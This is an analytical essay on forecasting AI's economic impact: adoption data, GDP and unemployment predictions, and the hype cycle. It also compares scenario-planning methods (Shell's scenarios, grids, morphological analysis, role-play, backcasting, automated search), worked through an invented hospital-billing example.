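A short dip in this series has misled people. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show large companies giving up on AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart with another year of data. The question had changed, so the two periods can't be joined into one series, but in the newer period AI use rose in firms of every size.

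Businesses have forecast their own adoption fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% expected to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve notes that actual use by the end of June was in line with this. In the winter of 2025–26, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using it within six months. The actual share was at most 20% in early May and had passed 22% by early October, so they were right to within a few months. But they were forecasting a small change that many of them had already planned, which is much easier than forecasting AI's effect on the economy.

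### Which predictions can be judged yet?

Predictions of AI's effect on the economy range from almost nothing to upheaval. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. Karger and colleagues collect several other predictions, including Daron Acemoglu's estimate for total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

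| Source and year | Prediction | Period | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 7% more global GDP | Ten years | Open |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | About 0.07 points a year more productivity growth | Ten years | Open |
| Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 1.5% more GDP | To 2035 | Open |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year more labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to AI | Ten years | Open |
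| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment of 10% to 20% | One to five years | Has not happened within one year; open until 2030 |

Amodei's warning is the only one in the table whose predicted period has begun, and payroll data to June 2026 show nothing like what he described. The warning does fit the evidence about who is most at risk, since young workers in exposed jobs are the group that has fallen behind. But their employment in those jobs fell by 11% in 43 months. If it kept falling at that rate until May 2030, it would be about 22% below its November 2022 level, less than half the fall he warned of. He expects AI to improve quickly, so he did not have a steady rate in mind. He also said only that AI "could" do this, so his claim would remain true even if the job losses never happened.

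Some warnings are too vague to judge at any date. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that AI would "create massive unemployment". In the quoted passage, he doesn't say when this would happen or how much unemployment would count as massive.

The ten-year forecasts raise a different problem, because nobody can observe the same economy without AI. An analyst has to compare actual growth with the growth that would otherwise have been expected, and growth varies from year to year for many reasons. Suppose it typically departs from its average by *s* percentage points, independently each year, and AI adds *g* points a year. The average over *n* years has a standard error of *s*/√*n*, so AI's contribution stands out by two standard errors after about

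*n* = (2*s*/*g*)² years

If *s* is 1, the OECD's upper figure of 1.3 points would be detectable in two to three years. Goldman Sachs's 7% over a decade, or about 0.7 points a year, would take eight or nine years to detect, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take about 800. National statistics can therefore never confirm a very small effect, although a large one could prove Acemoglu wrong fairly quickly. Even a clear rise in growth might have another cause.

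Until then, smaller studies offer a check on the reasoning behind the forecasts. Acemoglu expects a small effect because AI can do only some tasks profitably and many of those are worth little. The drop from a 180% gain in commits to a 30% gain in releases supports his general point that gains on single tasks shrink on the way to finished products. His assumption about AI's capability is weaker. O'Neill and colleagues note that the low estimates of AI's effect cover only models about as capable as GPT-4, while the highest assume artificial general intelligence. AI has improved a great deal since GPT-4, so his figure is probably too low for the whole decade, even if it describes the first few years well. Goldman Sachs's figure depends on widespread adoption, and it is unclear whether its ten years should start in 2023 or when most firms use AI.

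Claims of imminent mass unemployment were therefore hype, since they went well beyond the evidence of the time, but a forecast of several per cent more output over a decade was not. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), as cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, finds that many firms have adopted generative AI but few have so far perceived much effect on employment or productivity.

### The hype cycle as another fixed story

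Many people assume that a technology that disappoints at first will succeed later. The research firm Gartner has published its "hype cycle", a curve of expectations over time, since 1995. Expectations rise after an early breakthrough to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb more gently to a "plateau of productivity". Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future in California, made a similar claim, now called Amara's law, that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

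Both ideas have a plausible basis. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, so someone who expects it to be steady will be disappointed in the early years and surprised when the curve steepens. But this pattern applies only to technologies that succeed. Enthusiasts in the 1960s overestimated supersonic airliners in both the short run and the long run. They expected them to take over long-distance travel, but the last one retired in 2003.

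Researchers who checked the hype cycle found little support for it as a general rule. In a 2016 review, Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert looked for the cycle in Gartner's own reports and found inconsistencies. They suggested keeping the idea of hype and disappointment, but not necessarily Gartner's model. That year the investor Michael Mullany went through Gartner's annual charts from 2000 to 2016, which included more than 200 technologies. Only a handful had moved through the stages in order, and many appeared in only one year. In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

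These counts are rough. Gartner may drop a technology from its charts because the name has gone out of fashion or because everyone already uses it. There is also no agreed way to measure expectations, and a curve based on newspaper articles could look quite different from one based on investment. Still, if *The Economist* is nearly right, a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovery, whereas Gartner's curve shows every technology recovering.

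AI fits the curve badly. Researchers and governments lost faith in it in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, so it has already had more than one peak. In the short run, forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do and how much AI companies would earn, which is the opposite of what Amara's law predicts. The law fits jobs better, since early warnings about them were too strong. Because the curve has no dates, its believers can fit it to almost any outcome, reading a fall in investment as the trough and a rise as a sign that the peak is still to come.

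The hype cycle can narrow a person's view of the future as much as a choice between ruin and plenty. A planner who relies on it considers only one future, a slump followed by success, and leaves out both a lasting slump and steady growth with no slump. It also comforts people who have invested in AI, since it lets them treat disappointing results as a sign that success is coming.

### Why a long delay looks like failure

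Electricity is the standard example of a technology that took decades to show results. In 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity, the economic historian Paul David compared the two technologies in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Robert Solow had remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electricity. Thomas Edison had opened his first power stations almost twenty years earlier, yet electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

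Most of the delay came from how factories worked. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to every machine. Owners who bought an electric motor often used it at first to turn the same shaft, and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes usually required a new factory, and owners were reluctant to replace old ones that still made money. It took until around 1920 for electric motors to supply about half of factory power, and manufacturing productivity grew rapidly over the next decade.

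Such delays are common, though they vary widely. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how 166 countries adopted 15 technologies between 1820 and 2003. They estimated in 2010 that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. That figure covers only the time until a country started using the technology, and spreading it to most firms and households took longer.

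Measured productivity can even fall at first. Suppose 10 of the planner's 100 clerks spend two years redesigning the booking system around new software. The remaining 90 do the usual work, so output per clerk falls by 10%. The hospitals are building something valuable, but it doesn't appear in the figures until later, when productivity seems to jump. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Humlum and Vestergaard think Denmark may be near the bottom of one.

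Flat early data are therefore weak evidence about which future is coming. Suppose a planner initially thinks a technology is equally likely to fail, succeed after a long delay, or succeed quickly. The chances of flat statistics in the first four years are made up for this example.

| Future | Probability at the start | Chance of flat statistics for four years | Probability after seeing flat statistics |
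|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 33% | 95% | 46% |
| Success after a long delay | 33% | 90% | 44% |
| Quick success | 33% | 20% | 10% |

The flat statistics make quick success much less likely, but they barely help her choose between failure and delay. She needs evidence that distinguishes the two, such as whether hospitals are redesigning jobs around the software or letting their subscriptions lapse. The new tasks in Danish workplaces and the rising Census figures are more likely if AI will succeed late than if it will fail. They are only moderate evidence, because firms also reorganise around technologies that later prove disappointing.

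People can also rely too much on the example of electricity. They choose it because it succeeded, but someone in 1900 could not have known that it would. Its effect on productivity may have been less general than David's account suggests. In 2014, Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou compared electrification in American, British, French, German and Japanese industry and found no general boost to productivity from it.

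### Is AI spreading faster?

One objection to these comparisons is that AI doesn't need new factories. People can use it on computers and phones they already own, over internet connections they already pay for. Humlum and Vestergaard cite research showing that workers have taken up generative AI faster than any earlier technology. Comin and Hobijn also found shorter delays for recent inventions than for older ones, so a forecast based on their work should not assume another 45-year delay. AI tools have also improved faster than the dynamo, which was not much better in 1900 than in 1898. Programmers have received three generations of AI tools in about four years, and each increased their output.

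These are good reasons to expect AI to produce economic gains sooner than electricity did, but weaker reasons to expect them within a few years, because adopting a tool is only the first part of the delay. Most surveys count someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email once a week as a user, just as they count a firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI. A factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old shaft would have counted as a user of electricity too. The comparison of speed also depends on the starting date, which Comin and Hobijn set at a technology's invention. Workers took up AI very quickly after ChatGPT, but researchers had been building neural networks, the type of program behind it, since the 1950s.

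AI might also shorten the delay, which electricity could not do. An agent that writes software could connect a hospital's booking system to its billing system, test the result and draft the training manual, which now takes staff months. The programmers' records show little sign of this so far, because the later stages of their work have sped up much less than coding has. Some of the delay would remain even if agents did all the labour, because an agent can't decide who is liable when a bill is wrong, and an insurer may take years to accept bills that no person has checked.

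## How a small set of scenarios is built

The evidence so far fits both a lasting disappointment and a late success, so it would be risky for the hospital planner to base her training plan on one forecast. In scenario planning, a group writes a few different accounts of the future and checks how its decisions would turn out in each.

### From nuclear war to oil

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces the method to Herman Kahn and his colleagues at RAND in the 1950s. Kahn wrote hypothetical sequences of events leading to nuclear war and used them to persuade the US Air Force that a conflict with the Soviet Union could end in many ways. In France, the philosopher and senior official Gaston Berger promoted a similar practice he called *prospective*, which was more concerned with what ought to happen. *De Gaston Berger à la Datar* (Durance, 2012) follows it from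 Berger's centre to the national planning commission and then to the regional planning agency.

Royal Dutch Shell made scenarios famous, and Pierre Wack, who led the work there, describes it in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). His team compared each oil-producing country's reserves with its ability to spend the income, and concluded that no country had both ample reserves and a reason to pump them quickly. In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers. In three of them oil ran short, and in the other three there was somehow enough energy. One of those three required vast discoveries everywhere, producers willing to exhaust their reserves, and no wars or accidents. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of the necessary discoveries at 30% in each oil region. Even with only three independent regions, the chance of success in all of them would have been under 3%.

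The oil crisis came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than the scenarios had assumed. Wack writes that Shell was prepared for the event but not its timing, and that at most a third of its main decision centres had acted on the 1972 scenarios. In 1972 his team thought a shortage was the most likely outcome, and by 1973 they were certain of it. Shell's best-known success was therefore largely a good forecast, which makes it weaker evidence that considering several futures is useful.

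Wack argued that forecasts are usually right, because the world usually changes little, but fail at the major shifts, when companies need them most. He wanted planners to separate what is already bound to happen from what is uncertain. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, anyone can predict floods downstream within days. In the planner's case, most clerks who are now in their sixties will have retired by 2032, but it is uncertain whether insurers will accept bills that no person has checked. Her forecast of 30% combines both kinds of information in one number. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* also recommends the method as a remedy for overconfidence and tunnel vision.

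Today most groups build their scenarios from a grid with two axes. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The Current state of scenario development*, credit the grid to Wack and regret that many practitioners don't know of the two dozen or so other techniques. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, write that the grid was never central at Shell, and that Peter Schwartz popularised it after leaving the company. Wack's own account supports Wilkinson and Kupers. His colleagues in France built a two-by-two grid in 1970, with the supply of natural gas and the regulation of oil as its axes, but he found that it produced only obvious and conflicting strategies.

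### Eight stages for the hospitals

The standard procedure, intuitive logics, usually ends in such a grid. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes eight stages, following the researchers George Cairns and George Wright. Suppose the planner works through them with the heads of billing, booking, finance and IT. All the figures in this example are invented.

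In stage 1 the group agrees on a focal issue, the question the scenarios should help answer. Here the question is how many clerks to train by the end of 2032. The hospitals employ 4,000 clerks, and about 200 leave each year, so 2,800 would remain after six years if nobody replaced them.

Stage 2 is to list the driving forces, meaning anything that could affect the answer. The group lists the software's accuracy and price, court rulings on liability, insurers' rules, old booking systems, an ageing population, disputed bills, and wages in other offices.

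In stage 3, the group draws arrows between forces that affect one another and sorts the forces into clusters, each ending in one outcome. For instance, court rulings influence insurers' rules. Those rules influence how many bills software may send unchecked, which affects what share of the work the hospitals hand over to software. The group doesn't yet say whether that share will be high or low.

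Stage 4 is to choose "the two most extreme, yet still plausible" values for each outcome. The planner adds a middle value so that she can compare the clusters.

| Outcome in 2032 | Low | Middle | High | Difference in clerks to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of suitable work handed over (*A*) | 10% | 30% | 70% | 2,160 |
| Workload compared with today (*W*) | 90% | 100% | 140% | 1,460 |
| Clerks leaving each year | 150 | 200 | 300 | 900 |
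| Share of hours software could do (*C*) | 60% | 90% | 100% | 480 |

In stage 5 the group ranks the clusters by their uncertainty and their impact on the focal issue. Groups normally do this by discussion, but the planner can calculate the last column with

clerks needed = 4,000 × *W* × (1 − *C* × *A*)

She moves one outcome at a time from its low value to its high value and keeps the others at their middle values. Adoption and workload have the largest effects, and the software's capabilities, the subject of most AI forecasts, have the smallest.

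In stage 6, the two highest-ranked clusters become the axes of the grid. In stage 7, the group adds descriptors, which are short notes on what each quadrant would be like. The planner keeps *C* at 90% throughout and rounds the results to the nearest hundred.

| Scenario | Work handed over | Workload | Clerks needed | Descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar Offices | 10% | 90% | 3,300 | Simpler billing rules, cautious hospitals |
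| Paper Flood | 10% | 140% | 5,100 | Insurers query everything, courts blame hospitals |
| Quiet Offices | 70% | 90% | 1,300 | Simpler billing rules, trusted software |
| Machine Against Machine | 70% | 140% | 2,100 | Software on both sides argues over bills |

Stage 8 turns the descriptors into narratives. In Paper Flood, insurers start using AI in 2028 to query every large bill. In 2029 a court holds a hospital liable for its software's coding errors, and other hospitals stop buying such software. Patients then use AI agents to dispute their charges, and by 2032 the hospitals need 1,100 more clerks than they have today. Machine Against Machine begins the same way, but the court holds the supplier liable and the hospitals automate quickly.

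### Three decisions, four futures

The planner could train 2,000 clerks, train nobody, or follow a staged plan. Under the staged plan she would train 500 and pay a college 5 million to stand ready to train up to 1,500 more at short notice. Ordinary training costs 10,000 per clerk and training at short notice costs 20,000. Each missing clerk costs the hospitals 60,000 in overtime and late payments, and each surplus clerk costs 40,000 in pay and severance. The table gives the total cost of each decision in millions.

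| Decision | Familiar Offices | Paper Flood | Quiet Offices | Machine Against Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train 2,000 | 80 | 38 | 160 | 128 |
| Train nobody | 30 | 138 | 60 | 28 |
| Staged plan | 10 | 58 | 90 | 58 |

Training 2,000 clerks is the best choice only in Paper Flood and costs far more than the alternatives everywhere else. Training nobody does well in three scenarios but costs 100 million more than the best choice in Paper Flood. The staged plan is the cheapest in only one scenario, but it never costs over 30 million more than the best choice in any of the four.

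A decision's regret is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best decision available. Shell made a similar comparison in 1973, when Wack's team wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil disruption came five or 15 years late. Managers could then estimate how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon.

### Where futures drop out

Some futures are lost when the planner chooses the participants. Nobody from an insurer or the health ministry took part, so nobody suggested that the ministry might pay hospitals a fixed sum per resident, which would abolish most billing. Participants' superiors also influence what a group writes. Wack always included a scenario with no surprises, because managers tended to reject a set in which everything seemed alien. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, a later head of Shell's team interviewed more than 100 executives for three or four hours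 each to make sure the scenarios addressed their concerns. That probably made the scenarios more useful to the executives, but also tied them more closely to the executives' existing worries.

Stage 4 removes more futures because every outcome has to be plausible. Derbyshire and colleagues cite research showing that people judge plausibility largely by what has happened before, and argue that plausibility therefore restricts imagination much as probability does. The planner's colleagues might reject a tripled workload because no hospital has seen one. If it happened, the hospitals would need about 4,400 clerks even with 70% of suitable work handed over, more than twice as many as in Machine Against Machine. Wack at first did without the plausibility requirement and let his team consider any scenario that logic couldn't rule out, but he decided that this produced too many to be useful.

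Reducing the four clusters to two axes removes the most possible futures. Four clusters with two extremes each give 16 combinations, and the grid includes only four of them. One of the missing 12 is a future in which hospitals rush to buy software that works badly. If the software could do only 60% of the hours, Machine Against Machine would require 3,200 clerks instead of 2,100.

The four corners of the grid also leave out the middle of the range. With every outcome at its middle value, the hospitals need about 2,900 clerks. Training nobody would then cost about 6 million, and the staged plan about 26 million. A decision that does well in all four corners may therefore be expensive in the future the planner thought most likely.

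Finally, people may treat one quadrant as the forecast. When Shell used three scenarios, managers tended to pick the middle one as their best guess. From 1989, Shell usually wrote two. A grid of four has no middle scenario, but the finance director could base the budget on the Quiet Offices scenario because it needs the fewest clerks. In Millett's experience, teams and executives favour the scenarios that suit their company's biases and hopes.

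### How one AI think tank reduced 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* used a method that allows more than two axes. The team began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. These have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten stories.

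The team's choice of factors made some important futures unlikely to appear in its scenarios. It left out rapid uptake of AI and large job losses as separate factors because it thought both depended mainly on others, such as what AI can do. As a result, the method can't easily produce a future in which AI is very capable but few organisations use it. The planner's calculation, by contrast, ranked adoption first and capability last. Both choices make sense, because the think tank was advising governments on advanced AI, while the planner is deciding how many clerks to train.

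The team then removed combinations by ruling out pairs or triplets of answers. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the 512 combinations, or 128. The team dropped an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research because it thought this unrealistic. It also dropped the combination of powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, because misuse mattered more for policy, "not because it is unlikely".

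It also ruled out, on doubtful grounds, a combination in which there is no international agreement, one developer leads all others by at least a year, and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. The paper assumed that the last two conditions couldn't both be true, but on a literal reading they would be if a Chinese company were two years ahead of everyone else. Its explanation defines the American lead differently from its list of factors, so it may have excluded this future by accident.

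Twenty outside experts reviewed the drafts. To avoid commercial influence, the team excluded people who worked directly in the AI industry, at the risk of missing futures that only insiders would think of. The first draft assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. After the experts commented, the team added an ending in which the rivalry continues without a war.

These authors published their discarded factors and many of their reasons, so readers can restore a future they think belongs in the set. The planner's grid includes no such record. Starting with more factors doesn't remove the need to discard some. Convergence Analysis, an AI research organisation, estimates that people can reason directly about at most four to six factors at once. It describes a study in which 14 factors gave more than 15 million combinations, which Kilian and colleagues reduced to four scenarios using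 expert forecasts and a computer.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Practitioners have argued since the 1970s about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric did so for its four scenarios for 1980, while Wack's team at Shell refused to. Wilson later adopted Wack's approach. Others, including two of Kahn's former colleagues, developed methods that calculate probabilities. This may be why Wilkinson and Kupers say the American tradition came to emphasise likelihood, although Millett reports that Kahn had no use for likelihood.

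The best reason to leave probabilities out is that they may stop people from thinking about an unlikely but damaging future. If Paper Flood were labeled 5%, the finance director might never read it, although it is the scenario in which training nobody would do the most damage. The number would also look more precise than it is, because the probabilities people give depend on how finely a question divides the possibilities. Teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible, but they seldom agree on how likely it is. Before assigning probabilities, the planner would also have to define each quadrant as a range, such as "less than 40%" of the work handed over, because a scenario with exactly 10% handed over has almost no chance of coming true.

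The best reason to include probabilities is that many decisions depend on them. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning but accepts that few strategies work in every scenario, so planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely. For example, if the other three scenarios are equally likely, the staged plan has a lower expected cost than training nobody whenever the probability of Paper Flood is above about 14%. Treating all four scenarios as equally likely still assigns probabilities, in this case 25% each. If the group wrote two versions of Paper Flood and treated all five scenarios as equally likely, the total probability of Paper Flood would rise to 40%, although nothing about the hospitals had changed.

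Millett adds that people rank scenarios privately anyway, and that asking for numbers makes them explain their assumptions. At the research institute Battelle, he used software that started with a probability for each outcome of up to 24 factors. Experts judged how each outcome would change the chances of the others, and the program calculated which combinations came up most often. In a small version for the hospitals, the planner puts the chance that they hand over a lot of work at 40% and the chance of a heavy workload at 50%. If the two were unrelated, Paper Flood would have a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. But insurers that automate may both dispute more bills and accept more automated ones, so she puts the chance of a heavy workload at 70% if the hospitals hand over a lot of work. Machine Against Machine then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, which leaves 22% of the 50% for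 Paper Flood.

Millett had worked on more than 100 such projects and helped develop the software, so he was defending his own method. Many of his opponents were consultants too. He recommends probabilities mainly for organisations with enough time and a culture comfortable with numbers, so his advice is more modest than his argument.

Probabilities can shape a set of scenarios even when they aren't published. The Centre for Future Generations decided against assigning likelihoods so that policymakers would take each possibility seriously. But its team had already discarded some combinations as implausible, which amounts to giving them a probability close to zero. Wack also opposed probabilities, but Shell's exploration staff had used a 30% estimate to show that one of his scenarios was close to impossible.

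The objections are strongest while a group is still looking for futures, because a low probability is an easy excuse to drop one. They are weaker once the scenarios are written and someone has to spend money. The planner then only needs to ask her colleagues whether Paper Flood is more or less likely than 14%. Colleagues who say 20% and 40% disagree considerably, but both should choose the staged plan because both estimates are above 14%.

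## Methods that search for futures outside the set

The planner's staged plan works in all four scenarios on her grid. But the grid omits futures that could matter just as much, such as one where hospitals rush to buy poor software or one where the health ministry abolishes most billing. Planners have several methods for finding such futures, though there is little evidence that these methods work.

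### Listing every combination

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, starts with a table listing uncertainties and the possible states of each. Suppose a planner chooses five uncertainties about 2032 and gives each three states.

| Uncertainty | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Use of software | Low, middle, high |
| Software's ability | Weak, good, nearly complete |
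| Who pays for its errors | Hospital, unsettled, supplier |
| How hospitals earn money | Fee per treatment, mixture, fixed sum per resident |
| Disputed bills | Few, as now, many |

Taking one state from each row gives a combination, so there are 3⁵ = 243 of them. Four scenarios cover less than 2%.

The planner then compares the states two at a time and strikes out pairs that can't occur together. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, each with nine pairs of states, so she makes 90 judgements. If hospitals receive a fixed sum per resident, insurers have almost no bills to dispute, so she strikes out two pairs, the fixed sum with "as now" and the fixed sum with "many". Each excluded pair removes 27 combinations, which leaves 189.

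Her finance director may also want to strike out the pair of weak software and high use, because no sensible hospital would buy weak software. That would remove another 21 combinations, including the rush to buy poor software that the grid had already left out. The pair is unlikely but not contradictory. Tom Ritchey, who developed a computer-aided version of the method, distinguishes logical contradictions from pairs that people merely find improbable or unwelcome.

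Writing a scenario for each of the 189 combinations would be impractical, so the last step is to choose a few that differ widely. A simple way to compare two combinations is to count the uncertainties on which they differ. Any two of the following scenarios differ on at least four of the five uncertainties.

| | Rushed Software | Idle Software | No Bills | Steady Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | High | Low | Low | Middle |
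| Ability | Weak | Nearly complete | Good | Good |
| Who pays for errors | Hospital | Unsettled | Hospital | Supplier |
| Hospital income | Per treatment | Per treatment | Fixed sum | Mixture |
| Disputed bills | Many | As now | Few | As now |

These four scenarios include all 15 states. A grid that varied two uncertainties and held the other three fixed would include only seven. Most published AI scenarios don't develop futures like Idle Software.

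But scenarios that are far apart can still call for much the same decision. The planner's earlier formula and values give about 3,200 clerks for Rushed Software, 3,600 for Idle Software and 2,900 for Steady Change. No Bills would need a new estimate, because the formula assumes that hospitals still send bills. The estimates for the scenarios on her grid ranged from 1,300 to 5,100. If she chose by distance alone, the new set would hardly test her training plan, which the grid tested severely. She would do better to estimate the number of clerks for every surviving combination and choose a few that are far apart and also differ in that number.

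The work also grows quickly with the number of variables. The 14 variables in Kilian and colleagues' AI study form 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, and a common objection to the method is that nobody can judge so many carefully. But experts have to judge every pair of states that the variables can take, and 14 variables with more than 15 million combinations must have over 900 such pairs. At a minute each, experts would need more than 15 hours, and their last few hundred answers would probably be hasty. Because they compare only two states at a time, they could still miss contradictions that appear only when three occur together.

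Kilian and colleagues' study shows that researchers can apply the method to AI. The study ended with four scenarios, like an ordinary workshop. Its value therefore depends on whether those four are more useful than the ones a workshop would have chosen, and the count of 15 million doesn't help answer that.

Cross-impact balance, a related method, replaces the yes or no with scores for how strongly each state promotes or hinders another. A computer keeps a combination only if no state in it has a better-supported alternative. Suppose the planner's experts score nearly complete software +3 for high use and −3 for low use, and unsettled liability −2 for high use and +2 for low use. High use then totals +1 and low use −1, so the computer discards Idle Software. The planner loses the future she most needed to consider because her experts believe that good software finds buyers.

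### Playing the other side

Both of those methods produce end states with no account of how events lead to them. In a role-play, the participants create that account as they go. The finance director might play an insurer, while others play a software supplier and the health ministry. Each pursues their own interests and responds to the others, and a facilitator decides what happens after each round. The insurer might refuse to pay any bill until the hospital hands over its software's records, and the group would then have to respond to a possibility nobody had listed.

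The economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. This is a reason to value such games, because an opponent may think of some of those things. In ordinary scenario planning, the whole group works as one team and may settle on a story that everyone finds comfortable.

Avin compared ways of exploring AI futures, including novels, surveys, trend data and video games, and concluded that realistic role-plays had received too little attention. He thought hobby games about AI could mislead people in the same ways as fiction, which has to entertain. His conclusion led directly to Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. He also noted that gaps in the players' knowledge can slow or derail the discussion, and that a session depends heavily on the facilitator and on which experts attend.

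The players' assumptions also affect what they learn. Sarma and colleagues describe exercises from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined artificial general intelligence and how much time they thought they had. A group that plays once may learn more about its own assumptions than about the future. Playing again with a different definition would show how much those assumptions matter.

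Role-play has some experimental support as a way of forecasting. A 2002 study by Kesten Green used six conflicts and gave participants a short list of possible decisions for each. Groups that acted out the conflict chose the actual decision 64% of the time, compared with 28% for people who only read about it. But these were disputes between a few parties with clear interests, and nobody can yet check the outcome of a game about AI in 2035. An unexpected move in such a game is a useful idea from one player, but it doesn't show that a real government or company would do the same.

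### Working back from a chosen future

A group that uses backcasting asks what would have to be in place just before its chosen future, and repeats the question until it reaches the present. The group looks for a route before asking how likely it is, whereas in the standard scenario procedure a group can reject an outcome early because it seems implausible.

Suppose the planner wants software to do 70% of the billing work by the end of 2032 without any compulsory redundancies. Retraining the remaining clerks takes the final year. Installing the software everywhere takes the two years before that, and a trial takes the year before installation. Before the trial can begin, hospitals, insurers and suppliers have to agree who pays for errors, which takes two years. These steps add up to six years, so negotiations have to begin now, in December 2026, a deadline that a forecast of 30% adoption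 would not have shown her. If they start a year late, the target moves to the end of 2033 unless some of the steps can overlap.

Vicsek and Pinter recommended backcasting after their students in Budapest had struggled to describe good futures. It seems well suited to that problem because it makes people supply the missing details, but they didn't test it in their interviews. The method's past results are also hard to judge, because when a group misses its target, the route may have been impossible or people may have stopped following it.

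Moore's Law shows that a shared target can coordinate investment. The semiconductor industry based its plans on Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on a chip. Sarma and colleagues quote him as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to lose if they fell behind the curve. It is weaker evidence for backcasting, since Moore began with an existing trend and chips could in fact keep improving. A health ministry that announced a date for automated billing might coordinate hospitals in the same way, but it might also lead them all to buy bad software to meet the date.

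### Giving neglected futures detail and forecasting questions

The Foresight Institute's AI Pathways project describes two futures for 2035 that get less attention than a race to superintelligence. In one, developers focus on powerful tools that stay under close human control. In the other, AI development is spread among many groups, and people prioritize technologies that help defenders more than attackers. The institute worked with Metaculus to attach forecasting questions to the pathways.

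The questions make a story easier to check. "Society chooses safer AI" could describe almost anything, but a question about a particular law or product has a date and an answer. Forecasters can also disagree about one step without rejecting the whole pathway. Good questions are about events that would be surprising in other futures, because an event in a pathway may be just as likely outside it. Suppose a pathway has a 5% chance and includes an event that is 60% likely if the pathway is under way. If the event is 50% likely otherwise, seeing it raises the chance of the pathway only to about 6%. If the event is 10% likely otherwise, the chance rises to 24%.

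Detail can also lead forecasters who have just read a pathway to give it too much probability, because imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, as it did in Carroll's experiments. For a neglected future, this could partly correct the earlier neglect. Even perfect forecasts couldn't show whether the project had widened anyone's view. To find that out, researchers could randomly assign people to read the pathways or an unrelated text, then ask both groups to list the futures they consider possible.

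### Searching by machine

A computer can search far more sequences of events than a workshop can. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that does this without a language model. The analyst first writes down the facts that can change, such as whether two countries are at war, and the events that can change them. Each event has conditions and effects. For example, a country that is not already at war must mass its forces before it can attack. The analyst also lists what each participant wants, what the organisation cares about, and the drivers, which are the facts that distinguish one ending from another.

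The analyst then sets a maximum number of events, and the program looks for every chain within that limit that satisfies these rules. Each participant's action must serve its aims, respond to someone else's action, or prepare for an action that does either. The events must form a single connected story without contradictions. Something the organisation cares about must change, and the drivers must end up with different values from those the organisation expects. When several chains give the drivers the same final values, the program keeps only one. It measures diversity by the number of different endings, which it makes as large as possible.

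A simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise illustrates the search. It has two drivers, whether the oil cartel stays united and whether the region is at war, so there are four possible endings. If each scenario can have at most three events, the search finds two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows. The search leaves out a divided cartel in a region at war, which would take a fourth event, and a united cartel at peace, which Shell already expected. Wack, in contrast, always included a future without surprises.

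Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied the program to China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as they stood on 1 January 2021. The six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair could end at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible endings. With up to five events, the program found eight of these endings. Five pairs were at war in at least one of the eight: Iran and Israel, Iran and Ukraine, Iran and the United States, Russia and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States. By January 2026, three of these five pairs had fought, counting short exchanges of strikes, and none of the other ten had.

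Five pairs chosen at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time, but nobody who followed the news in 2020 would have chosen at random. The researchers also published the model after the wars, when they already knew which countries had fought. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test. A fair test would fix the model now and check it in 2031.

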